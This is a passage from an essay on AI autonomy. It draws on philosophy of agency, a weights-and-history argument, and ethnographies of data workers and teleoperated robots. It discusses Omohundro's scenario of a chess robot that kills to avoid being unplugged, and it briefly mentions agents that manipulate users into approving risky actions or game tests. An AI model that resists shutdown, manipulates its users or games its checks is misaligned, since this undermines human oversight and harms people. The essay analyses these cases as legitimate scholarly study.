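People aren't self-sufficient either. A surgeon eats food that others grew and works under lights that others maintain, but the surgeon still performs the surgery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to idealize a self-sufficient person unaffected by social relationships. More recent feminist philosophers have tried to rescue the idea with accounts of "relational autonomy", which don't picture people in isolation. Critics who say that a machine doesn't act autonomously if people maintain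 it are applying a standard that these philosophers rejected for human beings.

### Free will and the chess robot

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that don't result from manipulation. Some philosophers also think it matters how a person came to have those motives. If so, training might be relevant to whether an AI system could be autonomous in this way. The payroll agent worked on the overtime problem because a programmer asked it to, and nothing it did that night shows that it has this kind of autonomy.

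Johnson and Verdicchio argue that much of the public's fear of AI comes from confusing human autonomy with computational autonomy. People hear that a machine is autonomous and imagine that it has free will and interests of its own. They then infer that no programming could keep it under control.

Johnson and Verdicchio think that some scholars make the same mistake. Their main example is Steve Omohundro's scenario about a chess-playing robot that someone tries to unplug. Omohundro gives the robot a utility function, a formula that assigns higher numbers to outcomes that are better for its chess. Since nothing in this formula "gives a negative weight to murder", the robot will kill "out of the drive for self-protection". Omohundro adds that it would have reason to rob banks to get money for chess books.

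Johnson and Verdicchio reply that self-protection is a trait of living things, and that a robot could have something similar only if people's instructions produced it. They ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?", since a chess robot would also need sensors to detect a person, an arm that could hold a weapon, and software to control the arm.

They are right that "drive" is a misleading word, but Omohundro's argument requires only goal-directed behavior. The robot compares its possible actions by how much chess each is likely to lead to and takes the best one. Suppose it would win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if someone unplugs it. If only wins count, any action that keeps it plugged in scores higher than doing nothing. If its designers subtracted a million points for hurting someone, it would choose differently. The calculation involves neither free will nor a wish to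 live. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a similar view of AI agents in general, noting that a robot can carry out complex activities in a room without having humanlike beliefs about the room. Finding out whether any real system chooses its actions as the chess robot does requires evidence about how that system behaves.

The objection about the knife is more convincing for some machines than for others. A program that can only output chess moves can't stab anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio also mention a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users but never learned to use internet banking. The payroll agent is far less limited because it can run commands on a computer. It could delete the company's records even if no programmer had written an instruction to do so. A programmer gave it that access, which supports Johnson and Verdicchio's view that people are responsible for what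 such systems do, but doesn't make the agent any safer.

They are also right that some writers move from one kind of autonomy to another without justification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list seven definitions of AI agents. In one, from 1997, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Another defines agentic systems as ones that pursue goals without anyone specifying their behavior in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite that definition when discussing how general an agent is, and then write that more general agents can set their own objectives. This doesn't follow, because a system can choose its own steps without choosing its goal. The payroll agent opened the second file without being told to, but it was working on a problem the programmer had given it.

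Feng and colleagues avoid this mistake by separating autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. A supervised agent could also have aims that its user doesn't share, so how often a person checks on a system doesn't show what its aims are. Feng and colleagues worry that such an agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

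### Autonomy as a status

Some researchers who study technology and society deny that autonomy is a property of a machine. In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), a chapter in a book on autonomous weapons, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber treat agency and autonomy as "effects of discourses and material practices". They mean that how people talk about and work with machines determines what counts as acting autonomously.

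Timaite and Castelle apply this view to AI agents. They argue that agency is a status people grant, and that it depends on accountability. In their sense, an agent has rights and duties, and others can praise or blame it. They compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found that only one allowed for accountability. Its author, Cristiano Castelfranchi, thought an agent might be expected to return a favor.

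By this standard, the payroll agent's status depends partly on who gets blamed for its mistakes. If employees get the wrong overtime pay, their manager will probably blame the programmer, who would look foolish blaming the agent. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to get the public to see AI models as agents, since the companies could then escape blame for their products' failures.

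The relational view explains things that a performance test can't. California has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate, and a car can lose that permission without any change to its software. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others didn't.

Timaite and Castelle go too far when they call agency "a meaningless concept" without social accountability. The payroll agent fixed the program without help, whether or not anyone would have blamed it for failing. Evaluators who disagree about whom to blame for an agent's mistakes can still agree that it completed 76 tasks alone.

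That result wouldn't change Timaite and Castelle's minds, because they don't think a test can measure agency. They say it would count against their claim that today's AI agents have little agency if people or the law consistently held those agents accountable. They suggest asking users whether they would blame an agent for a failure, whether it can truly answer for its actions, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return. If users generally said yes and acted accordingly, AI agents would have agency in this sense. But this would support the relational theory, since the agents would have gained agency through a change in how people treated them.

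The theory is harder to test. Timaite and Castelle say it is based on evidence about how people in many cultures think about agency, so evidence that people regularly recognize agents without thinking about accountability would count against it. They also predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent" because questions like the one about gifts still sounded absurd. This prediction assumes that agents can't succeed in practice until people treat them as accountable. A company that relies on agents to do its programming overnight, without anyone blaming them or owing them anything, is evidence against that assumption.

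## Whether a system's human origins bear on how it acts now

The payroll agent worked alone from six until midnight, but it had learned to program from code and text that people wrote. An old objection holds that such a machine only carries out what people have put into it. Ada Lovelace raised it in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people "know how to order it to perform". The notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints the passage along with her reason for writing it, which was to guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers.

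A century after Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, Alan Turing replied that people may not meet that standard either. Turing (1950) doubted that anyone could be certain that a person's original work was not simply "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". A historian whose best book grew out of a seminar still wrote the book. By the same reasoning, having had a teacher doesn't count against a machine any more than against a person. This doesn't show that any machine does original work, since a machine may only repeat what it was taught, as a parrot repeats a sentence.

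Turing added that machines often surprised him. He thought people denied this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its next output from the earlier ones. But surprise is weak evidence of independence, because a shuffled pack of cards can surprise people too.

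Turing's remarks on learning machines are more useful. He suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, partly with rewards that made it more likely to repeat what it had just done, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works today. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but could still predict some of the machine's behavior. Lovelace's description doesn't fit a machine taught this way. Nobody could have ordered the payroll agent to correct the rounding in the second file, because nobody knew the rounding was wrong.

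### The genetic fallacy

The "genetic fallacy" is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin when that origin is irrelevant to whether the belief is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would reject her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. Some philosophers have also used the term more broadly, for confusing a thing's origins with its nature.

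The claim that AI autonomy is an illusion can lead to the mistake of judging what a system does now solely by how it was made. For example, the fact that people labeled a program's training pictures doesn't by itself show that the program isn't really recognizing dogs. A critic could argue that the program has only memorized the labeled pictures. That would be a good objection, but it is a claim about the program as it is now, and anyone could check it by showing the program new pictures.

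Facts about origins sometimes settle a question because the question is partly about the past. A forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one, but it is still a forgery because of who printed it. Similarly, the claim that a system learned without human help is about the system's past.

A belief's origin can also be evidence of whether it is true. In Klement's example, a person with good eyesight looks at a mat in daylight from a few feet away and concludes that the cat is on it. The belief is probably true, because beliefs formed that way usually are. It is harder to show from a belief's origin that it is probably false, because a critic would need to trace it to a method that is wrong more often than right. Someone who consulted a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers, has no good reason to believe that the cat is on the mat, but the toy is right about half the time.

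### Two copies of the same weights

In a trained AI system, the past affects the present only through what it has left behind. Let $W$ stand for the weights and $X$ for everything that reaches the system while it does a task, including the request, any files or camera images, and any messages from people. $H$ is the training history, such as who labeled the pictures and what they earned. $B$ is what the system does. Then

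$$P(B \mid W, X, H) = P(B \mid W, X)$$

Someone who knows a system's weights and input, and can work out what follows from them, cannot predict its output any better by also learning its history. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The equation uses probabilities because many systems choose at random among likely outputs.

A toy classifier with two weights shows why the equation holds. Suppose it describes each picture by two numbers, for how floppy the animal's ears look and how long its whiskers look. The weight for ears is 2 and for whiskers is −1. A new picture has the values 1.5 and 0.5, so its score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. A formula like the reward model's turns that score into a probability of about 92% that the picture shows a dog.

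Two copies of this classifier could get the same weights in different ways. The first could be trained on ten thousand photographs that workers labeled for a few cents each. For the second, somebody could type in two random numbers that happened to be 2 and −1. Both copies would give 92% for this picture and agree on every other picture, because their history isn't part of the calculation.

Large networks have billions of weights and many more steps than the toy. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that different datasets can produce the same weights, so no one can tell from the weights alone which data a developer used. However, *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites work showing that an exact match is unrealistic in practice.

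On a real server, the output can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, as well as on the weights and the input, but it still doesn't depend separately on the training history. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order slightly changes the total, and a busy server may use a different order from a quiet one. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran the same prompts through a model alone and in groups. With one widely used program in its default mode, the model's scores for the next token matched exactly in only 177 of 296 comparisons. They then wrote their own program, with a machine-checked proof that on a fixed setup the scores depend only on the text of the request and the reply so far. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons. The equation therefore assumes that the computer runs both copies in the same way.

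### When people supply the input or keep changing the weights

The equation also holds for a puppet, which doesn't move by itself. If $X$ includes every pull on the strings, then the pulls and the puppet's construction determine how it moves, regardless of the puppet maker's history. The same is true of NEO, the household robot, when an operator steers it as it does the dishes, because the operator's commands are part of $X$. The argument excludes only earlier labor from the question of how a system acts now, so evaluators still have to test the system without live help.

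Some of what people contribute to $X$ is work done earlier rather than live help. The payroll agent read files that programmers had written years before, and an agent may keep notes on corrections a user made last week and read them even if the user isn't there. An adviser who watches a car's camera feed and tells it which lane to take is giving live help, because the car needs the answer during the trip and hasn't found it alone.

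The equation also describes a system with one fixed set of weights. Suppose a company uses a filter to block banned posts, and people keep inventing new spellings to get past it. Moderators label the new spellings every day, and the company retrains the filter every night. On a given afternoon, the filter decides without them. But if the moderators stopped work, the filter might catch 95% of banned posts the next day, 80% after a month and 50% after a year. The company could truthfully say that the filter works alone for an afternoon, but not for a year.

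Training labor becomes more like live help as retraining becomes more frequent. If a system needed people to correct its weights every few minutes to complete one long task, those people would be giving live help, even if the company called it training.

### Why a car brakes for pedestrians and why it brakes now

Labelers still affect what a system does, through its weights. The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps to describe their role. He illustrates it with a computer mouse in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement and explains why the cursor moves now. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes and explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, say, turning up the volume.

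Suppose a man with a stroller steps off the curb at 3:42 in the afternoon, and the light reaching a driverless car's cameras triggers its brakes. Two years earlier, labelers had drawn rectangles around people with strollers, and engineers had written the software that connects such a detection to the brakes. Their work explains why the car brakes at this sight. If the labelers had put strollers in the same category as litter, the car might have driven on. The labelers and engineers can therefore fairly claim some credit for the stop, but they didn't decide that the car should brake at 3:42.

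A single rater usually has far less influence than the electrician, because each ranking is only one of many thousands.

A person can trigger a system's action without giving it live help. A user who types a question triggers the chatbot's reply but does none of the work of answering. NEO's operator both triggers and chooses each movement, and only the choosing counts against the robot's autonomy.

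Dretske defended the importance of the past. He wanted to show that facts about what a creature's inner states represent can be structuring causes of its behavior, even though biological events trigger that behavior. A full explanation of a machine's behavior would likewise include its training, but we don't need a full explanation to work out whether anyone is controlling the machine now.

### Implanted values

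Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, then has brainwashers give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

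Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, take this story from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. The two are psychologically alike in every relevant respect, so the difference must lie in how they acquired their values.

Harry Frankfurt's theory implies otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a theory about how a person's desires fit together, in which people act freely when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desires that move them. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) quotes Frankfurt as writing that, as long as this is true of a person, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt also required the desires to be reasonably well integrated with the rest of the person's psychology. If Beth's new values meet that condition, then on this theory she is as responsible for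 her long hours as Ann is for hers.

Philosophers who think history matters disagree about what kind of history a person needs. John Christman holds that whether people are autonomous depends on the processes that made them who they are. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsible agents must have come to see themselves, based on evidence, as people whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or resent. Mele requires only that a certain kind of past be absent. Roughly, people aren't responsible for an action if manipulators recently replaced their long-standing values without their consent and the old values would have ruled the action out. This applies only if they were responsible for the old values and the new ones leave them no real way back.

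Mele stops there because of some imaginary cases. In one, Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs, values and the ability to give up any value she has. If such a being is possible, she may be responsible for her first action, even though she has no past. Mele also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that grow up unconscious, receive a copy of someone's entire psychology, and then live for at most a minute. He doesn't take a position on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides in that minute.

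A newly trained AI model is more like Athena than like Beth. Even if it has values in the relevant sense, it had no long-standing values of its own for the training to replace. Mele's condition therefore doesn't count against its autonomy. The condition might count against a model's autonomy if a company retrained it after it had developed values it was responsible for, but such a model would have to be far more sophisticated than the payroll example requires.

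Hakli and Mäkelä nevertheless argue that a robot's origins would undermine its autonomy. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. From Mele's earlier work, they borrow the idea of a compelled value, which its owner can't get rid of and didn't arrange to be stuck with. Engineers have to give a robot some objective, such as a reward to maximize, or it would do nothing, not even learn. The robot didn't choose this objective and can't give it up. Whatever it learns afterwards grows out of a compelled value, so they conclude that it isn't morally responsible for the resulting actions. Hakli and Mäkelä defended the argument again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

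One objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of outside influence matters. But they also accept that a value can be compelled without coming from another agent, which makes it hard to say what is special about engineering. A baby is born with hunger and a dislike of pain, which it didn't choose and can never shed. If those count as compelled, the argument threatens human responsibility too. But if people can be autonomous despite them, perhaps a robot could be as well, provided it could examine and revise enough of its other values.

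The argument also fits some machines better than others. In RLHF, a reward model scores a language model's outputs only during training. Those scores produced the finished assistant's tendencies, but that doesn't mean the assistant is trying to maximize the scores.

Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about moral responsibility, their argument does not rule out operational autonomy. They write that robots at some point "gain autonomy in the engineering sense" and can act without continuous human control. Beth also works her twelve hours without anyone telling her to, which is what the dean wanted. A philosopher who thinks Beth lacks autonomy can accept that she and Ann would do the same things in the same circumstances, just as two copies of a model would, according to the equation.

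Their argument is also more about designers than data workers. A robot that learned everything in a simulation, with no human labels, would still have an objective that its designers chose.

### Swampman and the mistaken classifier

Other philosophers have argued that a being's past determines what its thoughts are about, or whether it has any. In Donald Davidson's story, lightning destroys a man in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks home and greets the man's friends. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognize them, since he has never met them, and that he has no thoughts at all. As Mele points out, such a view implies that Athena can't yet act when she first appears, because acting in the philosopher's sense requires thoughts.

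Ruth Millikan and other philosophers reach similar conclusions from a theory about biological functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that, on most versions, the function of a body part is what natural selection or a similar process selected it to do. A damaged gland can therefore still have the function of secreting a hormone it no longer produces. The same idea can explain how a thought can be wrong. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If the function of her thought is to indicate cats, she has made a mistake. If the thought instead meant whatever causes it, it would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she would be right. On some versions of the theory, learning can also give an inner state its function.

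These theories are controversial because they make the content of present thoughts depend on the past, as Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* sets out the opposing intuition that it is absurd to deny that Swampman thinks, since he has eyes and hands and laughs when someone tickles him.

If the theories are right, the people who label dog pictures help make it the classifier's function to detect dogs, because training selects weights whose answers match their labels. The classifier is therefore wrong when it answers "dog" to a picture of a fox. The copy whose weights somebody typed at random gives the same answer, but it isn't making a mistake, because nothing selected it to detect dogs. The theories give little support to critics who think that dependence on labelers makes a machine's intelligence less real, since they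 imply that the machine's answers get their meaning from human training.

Such theories bear on personal autonomy, because a being without thoughts can't live by its own values. History also matters to autonomy as Russell and Norvig define it, which depends on how much of an agent's knowledge came from its own experience. But neither Davidson nor Millikan gives any reason to rate Swampman's operational autonomy below that of the man he replaced, since Swampman gets home without help.

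### Training history as evidence

A hospital choosing diagnostic software can't work out from billions of weights how it will respond to every scan, and often the seller won't reveal the weights at all. The training history is useful here because learning $H$ can change what it is reasonable to expect for a given $X$. If the hospital learns that nearly all the training scans came from one brand of scanner, it should test the software on the brand it owns. Klement's point about unreliable methods applies here. An unfamiliar scanner is a reason for less confidence in the software, but it doesn't show that a particular diagnosis is wrong.

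Direct tests can make a system's history less important. If software correctly reads 980 of 1,000 scans from a hospital's own machine, the hospital has better evidence of how it handles ordinary scans than the training records could provide. The hospital would still want those records for a rare disease that didn't appear among the 1,000. Similarly, a company that knows some of a coding agent's training tasks had faulty graders should check whether the agent fixes bugs or has learned to pass the tests without fixing them.

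Some facts about data workers are much better evidence than others of where a system will fail. A hospital that uses software trained on labeled scans would learn almost nothing about its likely failures from the fact that customers never knew about the labelers. It would be more useful to learn that the labelers had ten seconds per scan and no way to mark one as unclear, because the hospital would then have reason to check whether the software gives confident answers about scans that a careful doctor would want to repeat. Pay may also matter, if labelers who earned a fixed amount per scan had to hurry to make a living.

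## Ethnographies and interviews: what they found and what they can show about capability

Companies rarely publish details of labeling work, so a hospital may not know that the people who labeled scans for its software had ten seconds for each one. Much of what outsiders know comes from interviews and from ethnography, in which researchers spend months or years watching a group of people work and talking with them. These methods give good evidence about the work. Some researchers also use them to draw conclusions about what machines can do, which is much harder to learn this way.

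### The judgment in small tasks

In *Ghost Work* (2019), Gray and Suri report on five years of research that began in 2013. Their team interviewed more than 200 people in the United States and India who did small online tasks for companies. The team also watched many of them work at home and collected tens of thousands of survey responses.

One of these workers was Kala, an engineering graduate in Bangalore who checked phrases for adult content on Microsoft's internal platform. She asked her two teenage sons about the phrase "chick flick", and the three of them decided it was harmless. Justin, a stay-at-home father, had to label pictures of camelback couches but didn't know what they were, so he spent a long time looking up furniture terms on Google. An engineer who later trained a model on these labels would not have known that a family had discussed one of them.

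Some labeling tasks have no single right answer. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe workshops they ran in which journalists and activists labeled news reports about gender-related violence in several languages. The participants had to limit how much context they considered and settle on labels they could all work with, which the paper calls "tactical consensus". A model trained on such labels learns one workable reading of the reports. If its developers also use the labels as the answer key for a test, they will count every other reading as an error.

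Sarah Roberts, a professor of information studies, documented this kind of judgment among content moderators in the 2019 book *Behind the Screen*. Roberts interviewed people in the United States and the Philippines who decided whether posts and videos broke a platform's rules. Those decisions can require recognizing slang, satire or a reference to local politics, often in disturbing material.

Gray and Suri also describe people who help while a service is running. Uber sometimes asks drivers for a selfie and compares it with the photograph on file. If a driver has just shaved off his beard, the software may suspend his account. To lift the suspension, a worker, perhaps in Hyderabad, must compare the two pictures and click "okay" before a timer runs out. Gray and Suri write that about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day, depends on such a check. They never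 watched one. They say they imagined the scene after spending time with people who do this kind of work.

The Uber example shows that a person can be part of a ride that seems fully automated, but it gives little evidence of how well the software recognizes faces. In the other 99 pickups, which went ahead without a worker's check, the software may have matched the photographs correctly, matched them wrongly, or never prompted for a selfie.

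### How the workers disappear

Part of the concealment comes from the way programmers hire people. A programmer who uses Mechanical Turk writes code that sends out a task and receives an answer, much as if another program had done the work. The customer learns only the worker's ID, such as A16HE9ETNPNONN. When Gray asked customers what they knew about the people doing their tasks, one replied, "Why would I want to know that!?"

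These workers can go unseen without anyone lying, and some of them benefit from being unseen. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, was paralyzed from the waist down in an accident and spent at least a year applying for jobs without success. He turned to online tasks partly because nobody would see his disability.

For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months studying online workers in Dhaka and Jashore, Bangladesh. The workers learned their trade by renting computers in internet cafés, following YouTube tutorials in languages they barely knew, and asking one another for help on WhatsApp. Clients hid the workers' role by making them sign nondisclosure agreements, forbidding them to show finished work in their portfolios, and sometimes threatening to sue if they claimed credit. To pose as Americans, some workers also used borrowed identity documents and software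 that hid their location.

Even the companies that hire data workers may not know who is doing the work. For *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, Posada interviewed Venezuelans who outlined objects in pictures for self-driving cars, moderated content or checked the results of a search engine. Some workers had several accounts, and some families shared one. Many had turned to this work when the country's economy collapsed. Olivia, a petroleum engineer, tested oil quality in a laboratory at the state oil company until it laid her off.

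This evidence of concealment is strong because a few cases are enough to establish that it happens. Two or three such contracts would show that clients silence some of the people who prepare their data, though not how many clients do so.

### Data faults that surface later

Interviews with developers bear more directly on capability. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews of about 75 minutes each with 53 developers in India, the United States and four African countries. They were building AI systems for uses such as cancer diagnosis, farming and road safety. The researchers were looking for what they call data cascades, in which an early fault in the data causes compounding problems that do harm later.

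One developer in India had trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. When the team deployed it, patrollers disputed the predicted locations, and the developers learned from talking with them that most poaching attacks had never been entered in the data. Other developers had trained models for eye disease on very clean images, and the models failed in use when a picture had small specks of dust on it. A system for detecting traffic violations could fail if the weather moved a camera slightly. Some of these faults took two or three years to be discovered.

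Cases like these link a deployed system's failure to a decision someone made about its data, and they give developers something specific to test. The paper's best-known figure is that 92% of the developers had experienced at least one cascade. This is the share of people who could recall such a problem, not the share of systems that failed. A developer who had one cascade in ten projects counts the same as one whose projects all failed. Sambasivan and colleagues chose fields where good data is scarce and found participants partly through personal contacts, so the figure may not hold for AI developers in general.

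The interviews also don't show that more careful data work always makes a model better. A few developers deliberately added noise to their training images so that the model would learn to ignore it. One who worked in healthcare said that lower-quality data often made a model more robust.

### A humanoid robot in the laboratory

Xu and Hauser (2024), in *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, describe a year of research in a university robotics laboratory. They made 45 visits of two to five hours each and followed 16 people working on two robots. One was a chair meant to carry hospital patients. The other was a humanoid they call Dra, which hung from the ceiling by a tether in case it fell.

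Dra needed a lot of help. In one session, the team tested new code meant to make the robot pick up an object like a hammer and put it in a box. The robot's reach was so limited that they marked the floor and table with bright tape to position everything exactly. The code didn't keep the robot steady, so one engineer braced its heels with his feet while another held on to it.

Late one night, the robot Dra reached for a bottle and shakily took off the lid while a person controlled it remotely, a setup the field notes label as teleoperation. The team watched in silence until the leader of the chair project shouted, "This is the future!" and everyone cheered.

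The team also made a cheerful video of Dra cooking instant noodles. Off camera, they opened the noodle packet, poured the water and swapped the foil seasoning packet for a plastic bottle that the robot's grippers could handle. They kept the cables, the tether and the operator out of the picture. But they displayed how much they had sped up the film and called it a "VR teleoperation demo" in the title, so anyone who read it would have known that someone was controlling the robot.

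Only an observer in the room could have described all of this preparation. Xu and Hauser were also able to ask why the engineers hid it. They compare the engineers to nurses who groom a patient before the family visits, and think they stepped out of view mainly because they cared about the robot and believed in what it might become. Whatever the engineers' motives, many people who watch the video may overestimate the robot.

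### Access, choice of site and delay

How much these researchers could observe for themselves varied widely.

| Study | When | Whom they interviewed | What they watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Suri | Five years from 2013 | More than 200 people | Workers doing tasks, often at home |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | May to July 2020 | 53 developers | Nobody at work, because of the pandemic |
| Posada | February to August 2021 | 38 data workers | No workplaces, because of the pandemic |
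| Rahman and Sultana | Eight months between May 2024 and August 2025 | 34 people, of whom 15 labeled data | 18 sessions at training centers |
| Xu and Hauser | One year | 7 roboticists | Engineers building, repairing and filming robots |

Researchers often can't choose whom to study. For *Deeply Embedded Wages*, Posada (2024) couldn't draw a random sample because the three platforms kept their workers' numbers and identities secret. Posada instead found workers through social media groups and asked them to introduce colleagues, but accepts that the results can't be generalized to all workers on the platforms. People who belong to online groups may be more experienced or better connected than people who work alone.

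*Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (Gray and Suri, 2019) divides workers into those who try a task or two and leave, those who work regularly, and dedicated workers who are "always on" and do 80% of the tasks. A study that mostly reached the first group could describe many workers accurately but miss how most of the work gets done.

Nondisclosure agreements may also forbid workers to name the client, and some workers may never have known who it was. A researcher can learn in detail how someone labeled pictures of streets without finding out which car company used the labels. Without knowing that, nobody can check how the labels affected a particular model. Rahman and Sultana say their research reveals AI's "dependency" on the workers they met, but it doesn't measure that dependency. Many of those workers designed graphics or built websites, and some of that work may have had nothing to do with AI.

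The choice of site can also determine what a study finds. Gray and Suri studied platforms that supply people when software falls short, so they were bound to meet people who step in for software. A service that had stopped needing such workers would have sent no tasks to those platforms, so they would have had nobody to interview about it. Their claim that, apart from some basic decisions, AI "can't function without humans in the loop" goes beyond this evidence, which couldn't show how many services ran without such workers.

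In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, a review of research on labor and computing, Qin and Cheon (2026) urge researchers to study managers as well as workers and to look beyond the workplace. Studying managers would help here because they may know how often the software hands a task to a person, while workers see only the tasks they receive.

A delay between research and publication matters more for claims about machines than for claims about work. In Hendrix's (2026) interview, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada explained that his Venezuelan research began after a colleague noticed a surprising amount of web traffic from Venezuela to data work platforms. He got funding for fieldwork in Latin America, but the pandemic forced the project online. He finished the main interviews in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and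 his book came out in October 2026.

*Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) argues, according to its publisher, that today's AI is "not artificial, autonomous, or intelligent" because it relies on people. Interviews from 2021 are good evidence of how platforms treated workers during Venezuela's crisis, and platforms may still treat people that way. But those interviews can't establish what a model released five years later does without help.

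The examples in *Ghost Work* have aged in the same way. Gray and Suri wrote that software couldn't reliably tell hate speech from sarcasm, and that correctly amending a tax return took human discernment. Those were claims about the software of 2019. Gray and Suri were also sometimes wrong about the technology of the time. They wrote that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, absorbed its predecessor's experience by playing against it, but AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself.

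Their main theoretical idea, the paradox of automation's last mile, holds up better. They argue that as software takes over one task, companies think of new things to automate, and these create new temporary work for people. Suppose 1,000 moderators check posts in English until the software can do it alone, and the company then moves them all to posts in Tamil. An ethnographer who came back after a year would find the office just as busy, even though the software had become much more capable.

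### What would happen without the workers

None of these researchers compared a system's performance with and without its workers. Gray and Suri could watch Kala decide that "chick flick" was harmless, but they couldn't see what would have happened to the phrase without her. Her work would have looked the same to them whether the software alone got 95% of phrases right or only 60%.

Interruptions might sometimes provide the missing comparison. Many of the Indian workers whom Gray and Suri met struggled to keep up their hours during the monsoon, when storms cut the power. If a company had nobody else to do the tasks on those days, researchers could tell from its error rate how much it needed these workers. But the company would have to share its records, and a large platform could probably send the tasks to workers elsewhere.

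This limits what fieldwork can prove about machines, but most of these researchers were asking about something else. Rahman and Sultana wanted to know how people get into platform work and cope with it, so they didn't need to test a system with any part of it switched off.

### From a steered hug to "a performance"

Yifan Xu, now Yifan Xu Miller, concludes in a 2026 essay for Just Tech that the machine autonomy in the headlines is a performance, a much bolder claim than the earlier paper with Hauser makes. Miller bases this on the year in the laboratory and on scenes from a technology conference. A speaker there asked a humanoid robot to "give me a hug", and it embraced him while an operator just out of the audience's view controlled its every movement with a headset and a remote. Elsewhere at the event, a humanoid finished an obstacle race while two engineers steered it and two more supported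 the frame that would catch it if it fell.

The hug shows that this robot wasn't acting on its own at that moment. Anyone in the audience who thought it was acting alone was mistaken, and whoever hid the operator probably intended that. But the essay's conclusion requires several more steps.

The operator's presence is evidence that the robot could not reliably hug someone on its own, because a company with a robot that could would have good reason to show it off. The robot might still have been able to do it. A company may use an operator even when the robot doesn't need one, because a mistake could injure the speaker or because it wants recordings of skilled movements for training.

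Some invented numbers illustrate how strong that evidence is. Suppose that 50 of 100 such robots can hug people safely on their own, and that companies use operators for 15 of these and for all 50 of the robots that can't. An observer who sees an operator is then looking at one of 65 robots, of which 15 could have managed alone. The chance that this one could has fallen from 50% to about 23%. The observer should have less confidence in the robot, but still can't be sure what it would do without the operator.

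This robot may not be typical of others, because a conference stage, a race and a research laboratory are all places where people are likely to bring robots that don't work reliably yet. A researcher could find out how common hidden operators are by listing every humanoid demonstration at a dozen conferences in one year and establishing who or what controlled each robot. If 90% had hidden operators, that would support a broad claim about demonstrations, but not about robots at work in warehouses or homes.

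Even if a robot has a human operator today, next year's version may not need one, since robots such as NEO learn from their operators' sessions. That training might fail, but the current use of an operator doesn't show whether it will.

The final step, to autonomy in general, fails because there are counterexamples, such as a Roomba that turns at a wall without anyone steering it. Even Dra's hammer task showed a small amount of autonomy under very favorable conditions, rather than just a hidden operator's performance. Engineers held the robot steady and arranged the table, but they were testing whether their code could move the arm, and they cheered when it eventually did.

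Xu and Hauser are more careful in the 2024 paper, where they write that robotic autonomy is "a property of robots that roboticists can achieve" and that this laboratory had only partly achieved it. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026), who studied a care robot, similarly describes autonomy as something that people work toward, negotiate and "(sometimes)" achieve. Both descriptions fit the fieldwork and allow that a robot could become autonomous.

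### Setup work in benchmarks, and a combined study

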